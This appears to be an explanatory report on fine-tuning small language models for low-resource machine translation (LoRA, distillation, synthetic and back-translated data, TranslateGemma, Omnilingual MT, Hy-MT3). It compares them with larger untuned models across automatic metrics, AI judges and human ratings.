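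Adding parameters does not correct mislabelled or badly translated training text. Kunz suggests that larger models might cope with machine-translated text better than small ones, or might reproduce its peculiarities more strongly, but the experiments used 125 million parameters and cannot show which. A larger model also cannot learn words that are missing from its training text. If the Upper Sorbian word for "cucumber" is missing, a model of any size has to guess it from a related language such as Czech, or find it in the prompt. The models that failed after 300 to 400 languages in the Bible test had between 3 and 120 billion parameters.

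## How does targeted fine-tuning work, and how much data does it need?

Fine-tuning for translation needs sentences paired with their translations, and in a low-resource language these are hard to find. Recent projects have mostly had another model write or translate some of the training data, and the amounts range from about a thousand sentence pairs to more than 600,000.

### How one example changes the model

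A training example consists of a request to translate, a source sentence and a correct translation. The training program checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the correct translation, and it combines the results into a single number called the loss. Lu, Stefanidis and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use the standard formula, which for one sentence is:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

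Here x is the source sentence, yₜ is the t-th token of the correct translation, and the sum covers all its tokens. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Khamis calculated it on the Tatar translations but not on the English text, so the model was trained only to write Tatar.

Suppose a model is translating "One of the cucumbers grew bigger" into Swedish. It has written "En av" ("one of") and is choosing the next word from three options. The numbers in this table are invented.

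| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *gurkorna* (the cucumbers) | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.46 |
| *tomaterna* (the tomatoes) | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| *morötterna* (the carrots) | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.23 |

The model calculates the probabilities from a score for each word. To reduce the loss, training raises the score of the correct word and lowers the others, with the largest drop for the most probable wrong word. In this example, the loss for the word falls from 1.61 to 0.78. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the parameters that produce the scores, not the scores directly. The model uses the same parameters for other sentences, so correcting one translation can improve or worsen others.

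### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an original matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

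The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α controls the strength of the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, B and A together have only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. But a low rank limits the kinds of change that LoRA can make to the matrix.

A variant called QLoRA also stores the original parameters in a compressed form. According to *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026), this lets people fine-tune a language model on consumer hardware.

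### Luxembourgish: learning from a stronger model

Song and colleagues had plenty of Luxembourgish text but few English translations of it. They collected 621,033 samples from news articles, dictionary examples and an existing corpus, and had larger models translate them into English. They used the pairs to train two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, to translate in each direction. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

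When learning to translate into English, the student imitates the teacher's translations. When learning to translate into Luxembourgish, it receives the teacher's English translation as the source and the original Luxembourgish as the correct answer. Any mistakes by the teacher are then only in the source text, so the student doesn't learn to write them.

Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 3B's score for translation into Luxembourgish from 0.36 to 0.89 on 300 recent news items, as graded by Gemma 3 27B on a scale from 0 to 1. That test probably overstates the model's ability, since it resembles the training data and ChatGPT wrote the reference translations. On FLORES-200, a set of sentences from web articles with professional translations, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.83.

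Both of these results come from the best of four training sets, which was generated by a GPT model with relevant dictionary entries in its prompt. On FLORES-200, the student scored 0.70 when its teacher was GPT-4o-mini without a dictionary, 0.52 when it was Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.51 when it was NLLB-200. The dictionary's benefit is uncertain because it raised the chrF++ score by less than one point.

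Song and colleagues also trained the students on smaller shares of the dictionary-checked data. The table shows chrF++ scores on FLORES-200.

| Training pairs | Llama, into Luxembourgish | Llama, into English | Gemma, into Luxembourgish | Gemma, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.10 | 36.79 | 20.78 | 37.77 |
| 1% (about 6,200) | 26.31 | 45.98 | 27.99 | 49.15 |
| 10% (about 62,000) | 30.65 | 50.51 | 36.12 | 55.67 |
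| 50% (about 311,000) | 34.67 | 54.35 | 41.69 | 59.94 |
| 100% (621,033) | 42.90 | 57.60 | 42.49 | 61.25 |

Fine-tuning on 1% of the data gave Llama 44% of its eventual gain in translating into English, but only 20% of its gain into Luxembourgish. Gemma's figures were 48% and 33%. This fits the evidence that models understand a low-resource language better than they write it. A few thousand examples help a model use what it already understands, but writing the language takes many more. Gemma's translation into Luxembourgish hardly improved after the halfway point, while Llama's gained another eight points. Each model went through its data once, so the models given less data also got less training.

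The method also worked with 10,000 sentences in other languages. With GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, Llama 3.2 3B's grade rose from 0.37 to 0.65 for English into Assamese and from 0.00 to 0.51 for English into Khasi, a language of north-eastern India. The final version of the study appeared in March 2026 as *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?*

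### TopXGen: writing the text first

Some languages lack even the untranslated text that the Luxembourgish method needs. In *TopXGen*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2025) generated it with Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model for paragraphs in the target language, each on a topic from a list of 67,573 Wikipedia subjects, and gave it sample sentences in that language and sample paragraphs in major languages. They removed near-duplicates, split the paragraphs into sentences and discarded any in the wrong language. NLLB-200 then translated the rest into English.

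The method assumes that a model can write acceptable original text in a language even if it translates poorly into that language, and that translation into English is fairly reliable. But unlike in the Luxembourgish study, a model wrote the text that the student learns to produce, so the student can pick up the model's unnatural wording.

This produced between about 58,000 and 143,000 sentence pairs for each of ten languages. Zebaze and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each language, which took about three hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). The table compares these models with the original Llama 3 8B, given five example translations in its prompt. The scores are from MetricX, where lower is better.

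| English into | Original, with five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 6.71 | 4.21 |
| Hausa | 10.24 | 5.20 |
| Igbo | 16.15 | 7.31 |
| Kinyarwanda | 21.11 | 9.91 |

A single model trained on all ten languages did slightly worse than the separate ones, so the languages did not help each other.

### Which text should the model learn to write?

Back-translation, which is older than large language models, makes training pairs by translating existing text back into the source language. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) compared it with other uses of the same text. They gave 1,000 sentence pairs to Llama 3.2 3B, along with 40,000 untranslated sentences in English and 40,000 in Odia, a language of eastern India. They repeated the experiment with Swahili.

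In their version, the model makes its own training data. It translates an Odia sentence into English, then learns to recover the original Odia from that translation. It also does the same starting from English sentences, and it repeatedly trains on the 1,000 real pairs. In self-distillation, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce its own translations. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English. "Similar text" comes mainly from the same collections as the training data.

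| Training | Odia, similar text | Odia, FLORES-200 | Swahili, similar text | Swahili, FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.18 | 4.95 | 36.77 | 38.86 |
| Self-distillation | 0.54 | 1.08 | 32.64 | 35.09 |
| 1,000 pairs | 25.13 | 18.03 | 39.10 | 37.97 |
| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 34.17 | 20.43 | 39.27 | 36.95 |
| 10,000 pairs | 40.91 | 21.73 | 45.27 | 40.56 |
| Back-translation and 1,000 pairs | 45.36 | 24.79 | 49.13 | 45.79 |

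Self-distillation made the model worse. After three rounds, 99% of its Odia translations contained no Odia script, and most were in English. Back-translation worked better than training on ten times as many real pairs, 10,000 in total. The back-translation scores in the table come from a version that searched slowly for the best intermediate translations. A quicker, less careful version scored slightly higher than the 10,000-pair model when translating from English but mostly lower when translating into English. Three annotators who did not know which system produced each translation also ranked the quicker version above the 10,000-pair model for translation into both Odia and Sanskrit.

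The gains in Odia were much larger on text similar to the training data than on FLORES-200. Part of what the model learned was probably the vocabulary and style of that data, so a test on similar text can exaggerate how well a fine-tuned model will handle other material.

### TranslateGemma: adding rewards

To make TranslateGemma, Google's researchers first looked for source texts that would benefit from many attempts at translation. They sampled 1 million passages for each language pair and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each one twice, once always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, they kept the passages where randomness improved the MetricX score most. They then had Gemini translate each of these passages 128 times and kept the best translation, which gave them up to 10,000 examples per language pair.

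For additional lower-resource languages, the researchers used human translations from two collections, SMOL and GATITOS, which cover 123 and 170 languages respectively. General instructions and responses made up 30% of the examples in the supervised stage, to stop the model from becoming too specialised in translation and losing its ability to follow other requests. The supervised stage ran for 200,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 12.8 million examples including repeats.

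The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model writes its own translations, these are scored, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more probable, rather than teaching the model to match one correct answer. The scores came from two automatic metrics (MetricX and chrF), a model that marks translation errors, another that marks unnatural wording, and a general measure of response quality. The two marking models identify particular words, so training can discourage a wrong noun without penalizing the whole sentence equally.

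This stage left out SMOL and GATITOS, so the smallest languages benefited less directly from it. Across 55 language pairs, the finished 4-billion-parameter model had a MetricX score of 5.32, better than Gemma 3's 6.97, but that result does not show how much each stage contributed.

### Tatar: eight thousand synthetic pairs

Khamis fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, for English to Tatar. Most existing collections of parallel text were too noisy to use. Filtering Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, left only 1,193 good pairs, so Khamis had DeepSeek-R1 generate 7,995 more. LoRA training on compressed parameters took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

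The model scored 24.38 on chrF++ after training on the Tatoeba pairs and 32.02 after training on the synthetic ones. Khamis concludes that the quality of the data matters more than its volume, but the synthetic set was also almost seven times larger. Khamis gives no score for the untuned model, so the experiment does not show how much fine-tuning improved it, or whether the Tatoeba pairs helped.

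### Can LoRA learn enough?

Song and colleagues advise against LoRA for translation. They report spBLEU scores, which count sequences of tokens shared with the reference translation. On the 300 Luxembourgish news items, Llama 3.2 3B scored about 13 with LoRA and 42 with full fine-tuning. LoRA also made hallucinations more common.

LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by so much that its settings may partly explain the gap. On the same test, Gemma 2 2B did slightly better with full fine-tuning on 1% of the data than with LoRA in any setting. Song and colleagues set α to 8 and used ranks (r) of 32 to 128, so the usual multiplier, α/r, scaled LoRA's additions by a quarter or less. Khamis set both α and r to 64, for a multiplier of 1. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* cites earlier research that found α/r unstable and replaced it with α/√r. At rank 32, this would have made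 the Luxembourgish multiplier more than five times larger.

Song and colleagues may also have applied LoRA to too little of the model. Their LoRA training left out the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens. In *Quality or Quantity?*, Iyer, Malik and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to adapt models to Indigenous languages of the Americas, and the models' chrF++ scores almost doubled when the researchers also trained the embeddings. Google's researchers, however, kept TranslateGemma's embeddings fixed because this helped with languages and scripts that were not in the training data.

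Other comparisons suggest that LoRA works best when the model has less to learn. It came close to full fine-tuning in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2025), which adapted an English–Spanish system to new subjects, but scored 28% to 52% lower in *IsharaBART* (2026), on Bangla sign language. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports almost no average difference in a small comparison, but about a third of the time one method raised a score while the other lowered it. A model can still learn a good deal about a low-resource language through LoRA, since Bathla and colleagues used QLoRA for their fine-tuning and back-translation in Odia.

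### How the amounts compare

The first five projects in this table used fine-tuning on a fairly small scale. The last two began with continued pretraining.

| Project | Model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bathla and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 pairs and 40,000 untranslated sentences in each language |
| Khamis | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,193 or 7,995 pairs |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Up to 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair, plus human translations and general instructions |
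| Zebaze and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | About 58,000 to 143,000 synthetic pairs per language |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B | 621,033 pairs from each teacher |
| Iyer and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 0.7 billion tokens in 12 languages, then fine-tuning |
| Shang and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Up to about 3 billion tokens for each of 46 languages, then about 264,000 pairs |

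Both continued pretraining efforts are far larger than the Tatar project, whose synthetic pairs contain about 200,000 words. Iyer and colleagues list earlier programmes that continued pretraining Llama models on 20 billion to 100 billion tokens. For Omnilingual MT, Alastruey and colleagues ran continued pretraining for up to 50,000 steps on 256 GPUs, using both ordinary documents and translations. After such pretraining, fine-tuning may need very little data for each language pair. Many of the translation directions in Shang and colleagues' fine-tuning set have just 100 sentence pairs each.

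### Is a small amount of good data enough?

How much data fine-tuning needs depends on what the model already knows. *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on 32 sentence pairs was enough to bring out strong translation ability. Iyer and colleagues point out that such results come from languages with billions of tokens in the pretraining data. For the low-resource languages they studied, more parallel text helped greatly in both continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

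Eschbach-Dymanus, Essenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of LLM Domain Adaptation for Business IT Machine Translation*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to translate software text from English into French, a major language the model had already learned. The first 10,000 translation pairs greatly improved its translations, and further data, up to 90,000 pairs, brought smaller gains. The researchers attribute most of the initial gain to the model adjusting to the prompt and the task.

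A model cannot learn much vocabulary from a dataset of that size. The synthetic Tatar translations contain about 86,000 words, so a word that occurs once per million words has only about an 8% chance of appearing in them. A model that did not learn such a word in pretraining will probably not learn it from these examples.

Adding data also helps less as the dataset grows. In experiments by Bathla and colleagues, the first 20,000 untranslated sentences per language raised the xCOMET score for translation into Odia from 42.1 to 61.0, but doubling the text from 40,000 to 80,000 sentences raised it only from 66.3 to 67.9.

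Data quality matters at any dataset size. Bathla and colleagues compared two Odia collections as sources for back-translation, and one gave better results even on test sentences from the other. Ordinary web text improved translation into Odia but sometimes made translation into English worse. This may be because, as the earlier research on small datasets suggests, errors in the English text do more harm than errors in the less familiar language, perhaps because the model already writes English well and bad examples can weaken that ability.

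A few bad examples can also do a lot of damage. Some of the synthetic data that Llama 3.3 70B generated for Luxembourgish repeated the same words endlessly, and student models trained on it did the same.

Varying the topics in the training text helps too, though less than using a better model to write it. In tests on Sundanese, a language of Indonesia, Zebaze and colleagues cut the list of topics from 67,573 to 509. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's score fell from 18.15 to 16.97 on BLEU, which measures words and phrases shared with a reference translation. With the full list, having GPT-4o-mini write the text instead of Gemma raised the score from 18.15 to 20.51.

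In a comparison of 863 synthetic pairs with 863 professional translations, the synthetic pairs did better than one professional collection for Hausa and about as well as another for Igbo, but they were not consistently better. The full synthetic sets, more than 100 times larger, beat the best results from either professional collection by at least 3 BLEU points.

Lu and colleagues report better results in seven Asian languages after discarding 97.1% of the training data, the boldest claim that data quality matters more than quantity. However, their comparison includes a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a size Google did not release, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

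## Can a smaller fine-tuned model translate better than a larger untuned one?

A smaller fine-tuned model can translate better than a larger untuned one, especially if its developers have also trained it on a lot of text in the target language. But most of the evidence is automatic scores, and the larger models in these comparisons are rarely the best available.

The table below lists the most direct comparisons, including two from late 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes translation models from the Chinese company Tencent that cover 102 languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Canadian company Cohere that covers 50. "AI judge" means that other language models graded the translations from 0 to 100. The MQM row and the five-language row show averages of the scores for each language pair.

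| Smaller tuned model | Larger untuned model | Measure | Tuned | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B | MetricX, 55 pairs (lower is better) | 3.60 | 4.04 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B | COMET, 55 pairs | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B | MQM by professional translators, 10 pairs (lower is better) | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Omnilingual MT 1B | Llama 3 70B | chrF++, to and from English | 33.5 | 32.9 |
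| Omnilingual MT 8B | Llama 3 70B | chrF++, to and from English | 36.7 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | MetricX, English into five languages (lower is better) | 6.58 | 7.44 |
| Hy-MT3 7B | Gemma 4 31B | AI judge, English and 64 lower-resource languages | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| North Small Translate 218B | Mistral Large 3 675B | AI judge, WMT 2026 test | 83.6 | 81.6 |

The smaller model has the better score in every row except the one with human judges.

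### Metrics and translators disagree about TranslateGemma

On MetricX, TranslateGemma 12B beat the untuned Gemma 3 27B in 53 of 55 language pairs, losing only on translation into Zulu and, very narrowly, Punjabi. But professional translators scored the larger model higher in seven of ten pairs. They scored the smaller one higher only for English into Italian and, by 0.1 points, English into Marathi.

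Seven of the ten pairs appear in both tests. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| English into | MetricX, TranslateGemma 12B | MetricX, Gemma 3 27B | MQM, TranslateGemma 12B | MQM, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.17 | 2.60 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| German | 1.36 | 1.63 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Marathi | 3.47 | 4.11 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Korean | 2.97 | 3.43 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 5.36 | 5.92 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
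| Chinese | 2.07 | 2.47 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Serbian | 2.68 | 3.75 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

MetricX scores and the translators' ratings differ most for Serbian. The 12-billion-parameter model had a slightly better MetricX score than the tuned 27-billion-parameter model (2.68 against 2.78, where lower is better), but the translators gave it nearly twice as many penalty points (15.8 against 8.7).

Whether tuning or size matters more also depends on the measure. Averaged over these seven pairs, tuning the 27-billion-parameter model improved its MetricX score by 0.82, while the two tuned models differed by only 0.28. On MQM, tuning improved the score by 0.96, but the two tuned models differed by 2.04, so size mattered about twice as much as tuning in the translators' judgement.

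One likely reason is that Google also used MetricX as a reward in training, so the tuned models had learned to produce translations that get good MetricX scores. On COMET, which was not used as a reward, the smaller model leads by only 0.4 points, while the untuned 27-billion-parameter model beats the untuned 12-billion-parameter one by 1.5 points.

The texts also differed. The translators read novels, news and social media posts from the 2025 WMT evaluation, whose organisers had deliberately picked difficult documents for the news and social media portions. A larger model may have a bigger advantage on difficult texts. MetricX scores for the texts the translators read would help separate the two explanations.

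The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes the 12-billion-parameter model as competitive with the larger Gemma 3, especially in high-resource languages. The human evaluation scores do not really support this. The smaller model did better in Italian but clearly worse in German, Korean and Chinese, and the two models' scores were closest in Swahili and Marathi.

Fine-tuning improved translation in most language pairs when the tuned and untuned models were the same size. At 27 billion parameters, it reduced the MQM error score from 4.7 to 3.1 in Marathi and from 5.2 to 4.2 in Swahili, but it made little difference when translating into German and made translation from Japanese into English worse. For most of these languages, however, a tuned model with 15 billion fewer parameters still translated worse than the larger untuned one.

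The 2025 WMT evaluation of 60 translation systems had a similar result. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a specialised translation model, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic rankings could overrate systems that produce several translations and use a quality metric to choose among them.

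### Where Omnilingual MT's small models win

Averaged over all languages, the small specialised models built by Alastruey and colleagues match or beat Llama 3 70B, which is why they call specialisation "perhaps a more reliable path" than scale. But the smallest model's result depends on how much parallel text a language has. The table shows chrF++ scores on BOUQuET for four of the project's five resource levels.

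| Direction and resource level | Omnilingual MT 1B | Omnilingual MT 8B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English, high | 56.5 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| From English, low | 25.1 | 30.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| From English, extremely low | 14.9 | 18.8 | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| From English, zero | 12.3 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Into English, high | 63.0 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| Into English, low | 34.7 | 38.7 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
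| Into English, extremely low | 24.1 | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Into English, zero | 19.9 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 24.6 |

The 1-billion-parameter model translates low-resource languages better than Llama 3 70B in both directions. It does worse in high-resource languages, where the larger model was trained on a great deal of text. It also does worse in the two language groups with the least text, where the smaller model may have too few parameters to learn efficiently from so little data.

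The 8-billion-parameter model beats Llama 3 70B at every level in the table except zero-resource. At that level, translations from English score between 12 and 14, not far above the scores for unrelated sentences in the Uralic study. Neither model is therefore likely to be very useful for zero-resource languages.

Llama 3 70B was not the strongest untuned model in the comparison. Averaged over both directions, Gemma 3 27B scored 34.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 34.5, both above the 1-billion-parameter translation model's 33.5. The translation model's 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions beat every general-purpose model tested. The researchers ran GPT-OSS at its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have scored higher with more reasoning.

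Specialised training improved translation from English into low-resource languages more than a roughly ninefold increase in model size did. Untuned Llama 3 8B scored 13.1, and the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 23.7. Omnilingual MT 8B, a specialised translation model built on a Llama 3 model, scored 30.8.

That training was far heavier than ordinary fine-tuning, so the result does not show what a few thousand sentence pairs could achieve.

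Human ratings suggest that the improvement is large enough for readers to notice. When translating into languages with less text, Omnilingual MT averaged 2.99 on the project's five-point scale, compared with 1.61 for the strongest existing system, which is roughly the difference between a minor mistake and an important one. However, the strongest existing system was the one with the best automatic scores, and it may sometimes have been another specialised translation model. The ratings are good evidence that the training worked, but they don't directly test a small tuned model against a large untuned one.

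### Learning from a larger model

Zebaze and colleagues used FLORES-200 to compare several larger models with their TopXGen models, which were trained on text generated by Gemma 3 27B. The table shows MetricX scores for translation from English, where lower is better.

| English into | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | NLLB-200 3.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 6.25 | 5.15 | 6.21 | 4.81 | 6.11 |
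| Hausa | 5.20 | 5.90 | 5.54 | 4.84 | 2.46 |
| Igbo | 7.31 | 8.37 | 10.89 | 7.56 | 4.89 |
| Kinyarwanda | 9.91 | 13.45 | 14.83 | 7.92 | 4.58 |
| Nepali | 4.21 | 4.31 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 6.60 |

The fine-tuned models beat Llama 3.1 70B in every language except Basque, though only narrowly in Nepali. Their lead is largest in Kinyarwanda, where the untuned model is weakest. MetricX was not used as a reward in this training. The fine-tuned model also scores higher on BLEU in Hausa, Igbo and Kinyarwanda, but Llama 3.1 70B scores higher in Nepali.

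Gemma 3 27B, which wrote the training text, still did better than the fine-tuned models in four of the five languages. In Igbo, the fine-tuned model narrowly beat Gemma. This fits the assumption behind the method, that Gemma writes Igbo better than it translates into Igbo. But for most of these languages, anyone with enough computing power to run Gemma 3 27B would get better translations by using it directly.

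The gap narrowed when the fine-tuned model used a slower search, keeping the five most promising partial translations as it wrote instead of always taking the most probable next token. This improved its score from 9.91 to 8.51 in Kinyarwanda and from 6.25 to 5.27 in Basque. Zebaze and colleagues did not report results with the same search for the larger general-purpose models, which might also have improved.

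NLLB-200 did best in Hausa, Igbo and Kinyarwanda by a wide margin, although it dates from 2022 and the version tested has only 3.3 billion parameters. The same Meta project produced both NLLB-200 and FLORES-200, which may give the model a slight advantage on this test. In the Omnilingual MT comparison, it also averaged 34.6 on BOUQuET, level with GPT-OSS 120B.

Fine-tuning can further improve NLLB-200 in a particular language. In *Rethinking Low-Resource MT* (2025), a fine-tuned NLLB model outperformed most of the general-purpose language models at translating from English into Faroese, but not Claude 3.5.

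### When does the smaller model win?

The smaller model is most likely to translate better when its fine-tuning taught it enough of the target language. Its chances also improve if the larger model is about the same age and does not reason before answering.

Translation quality depends greatly on whether a model covers the language. Tencent's previous translation models, Hy-MT2, covered 38 languages. The table compares them with Hy-MT3 and the untuned Gemma 4 on 33 widely supported languages and on 64 lower-resource languages that Hy-MT2 did not cover. An AI judge scored translations to and from English.

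| Model | 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 7B (tuned) | 90.0 | 38.8 |
| Hy-MT2 30B (tuned) | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| Hy-MT3 7B (tuned) | 93.6 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (untuned) | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (untuned) | 93.2 | 85.8 |

Hy-MT2 7B did slightly better than the small Gemma 4 E4B in the 33 languages but scored about 30 points lower in the other 64. After Tencent added those 64 languages to the training for Hy-MT3, the 7-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 model beat Gemma 4 31B. The results do not show whether the earlier tuning damaged Hy-MT2's ability in the other languages or the underlying model was already weak in them.

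Other translation models show the same pattern. Hunyuan-MT 7B, an earlier Tencent model, had the lowest average of the 16 systems in the Omnilingual MT test on BOUQuET. Tower+, a tuned model with 72 billion parameters, had the highest score in that test from high-resource languages into English (66.5), but it scored only 15.2 from English into low-resource languages, compared with 24.0 for untuned Gemma 3 27B. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, general-purpose language models beat those tuned for translation, perhaps because the tuned models' extra training included little Esperanto.

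Even TranslateGemma, which was trained on a very wide range of languages, did not beat Gemma 3 at the same size in the Omnilingual MT comparison. Its average chrF++ score was 33.9 against Gemma 3's 34.1 on BOUQuET, and 43.8 against 44.8 on FLORES+, a later version of FLORES-200. When translating from English, it did slightly better than Gemma 3 in extremely low-resource and zero-resource languages but worse in low-resource and high-resource ones. These scores may understate TranslateGemma's quality because its training also rewarded natural wording. The researchers also had to adapt its fixed prompt for languages it did not officially support.

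Fine-tuning a smaller model on a language is not enough to make it beat a larger one if it was weak in that language beforehand. Even after training on synthetic Zulu examples, TranslateGemma 12B scored 10.73 on MetricX for English into Zulu, worse than the larger untuned Gemma's 9.05. Its lead over that model was 17% in German but only about 5% in Icelandic and 4% in Latvian and Estonian.

The difference is clearer for TranslateGemma 4B. It beat the untuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma in Spanish (2.51 against 2.75, where lower is better) but did much worse in Icelandic (15.54 against 12.16) and Zulu (18.29 against 14.80).

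By contrast, Omnilingual MT's smaller models have their greatest advantage in languages with less text, probably because they learned more from their training. Their continued pretraining added much more text in the languages themselves, while TranslateGemma's examples mainly improved the use of what Gemma had already learned. A small model with light fine-tuning is therefore a better choice for a language that its base model already handles fairly well. For a language that the base model handles poorly, the small model needs much more training, and without it a larger model may still do better.

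The age of the models also matters, because an advantage from tuning can disappear when the next generation of general-purpose models comes out. In a comparison by Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, Command A Translate, a tuned model with 111 billion parameters that Cohere released in 2025, scored 70.0 on the WMT 2026 test. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model with less than a third as many parameters and no translation tuning, scored 79.5. On the four groups of tests in *Hy-MT3*, the tuned Tower+ 72B averaged 54.0, while the much smaller, untuned Gemma 4 E4B averaged 60.0.

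A larger model can also close the gap by reasoning before it translates. Hy-MT3 7B, which answers directly, scored 90.4 on the 64 lower-resource languages, against 85.8 for Gemma 4 31B when it also answered directly. Gemma's score rose to 90.5 when it reasoned first. Reasoning takes more computing time, so the smaller model still needs far less computation for about the same quality.

Cohere's North Small Translate also answers without reasoning. It has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token, while Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion and uses 41 billion. Although North Small Translate is smaller by either count, it scored higher with the AI judge and on xCOMET.

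Command A+, Cohere's general-purpose model, is the same size as North Small Translate and built on the same foundation. The AI judge scored North Small Translate higher on the WMT 2026 test, at 83.6 to 76.5, but xCOMET scored Command A+ slightly higher on an older set of texts, at 81.0 to 80.6. Cohere had used the same kind of AI judging to filter its training translations, which may have inflated North's score on the WMT test, much as MetricX may have inflated TranslateGemma's results.

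### The strongest general-purpose models of 2026

The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 still did better than the best small translation models in most of Tencent's tests. The table compares them on 64 lower-resource languages paired with English and on five languages of China paired with Mandarin: Tibetan, Uyghur, Cantonese, Mongolian in its traditional script and Kazakh in Arabic script. TransRubric is Tencent's own AI judge. GEMBA is an older method from other researchers, and Tencent ran it with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. The models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reasoned before answering.

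| Model | 64 languages, TransRubric | 64 languages, GEMBA | Languages of China, TransRubric | Languages of China, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 69.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 71.8 |
| Hy-MT3 30B | 92.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| Hy-MT3 7B | 90.4 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| Hy-MT3 1.8B | 77.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 60.9 |
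| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 85.8 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 55.4 |

On the 64 lower-resource languages, all three leading models beat Hy-MT3 30B on both scores, but by fewer than four points. Hy-MT3 30B uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it probably costs a small fraction as much to run.

A small specialised model compares best with larger general ones on the languages of China. There, Hy-MT3 1.8B beat Gemma 4 31B by 21 points on TransRubric and more than five on GEMBA, though Gemma has about 17 times as many parameters. The larger Hy-MT3 30B scored level with Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly above Gemini 4 Argon on GEMBA, but well behind both Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol on TransRubric.

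The choice of judge may affect these rankings. TransRubric averages the scores given by two language models, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also tested as a translator. With reasoning, it scored 96.6 on the 64 languages, the highest TransRubric score of any model. On GEMBA, it came fifth, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first.

AI judges' scores now match human ratings more closely than older metrics do, at least in some languages. On the eight main language pairs of WMT's 2026 metrics evaluation, TransRubric's average agreement with human ratings was 0.83, compared with 0.75 for chrF and 0.74 for COMET. That test used a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators, but only on translations between Chinese and English.

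It is less clear how well such judges work in low-resource languages. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere found that reinforcement learning with an AI judge made North Small Translate worse in a few of them, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. If a judge is too weak to train a model in a language, its scores for that language are also a poor basis for comparing models. *Hy-MT3* omits Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami, three small European languages, from its WMT 2026 test results.

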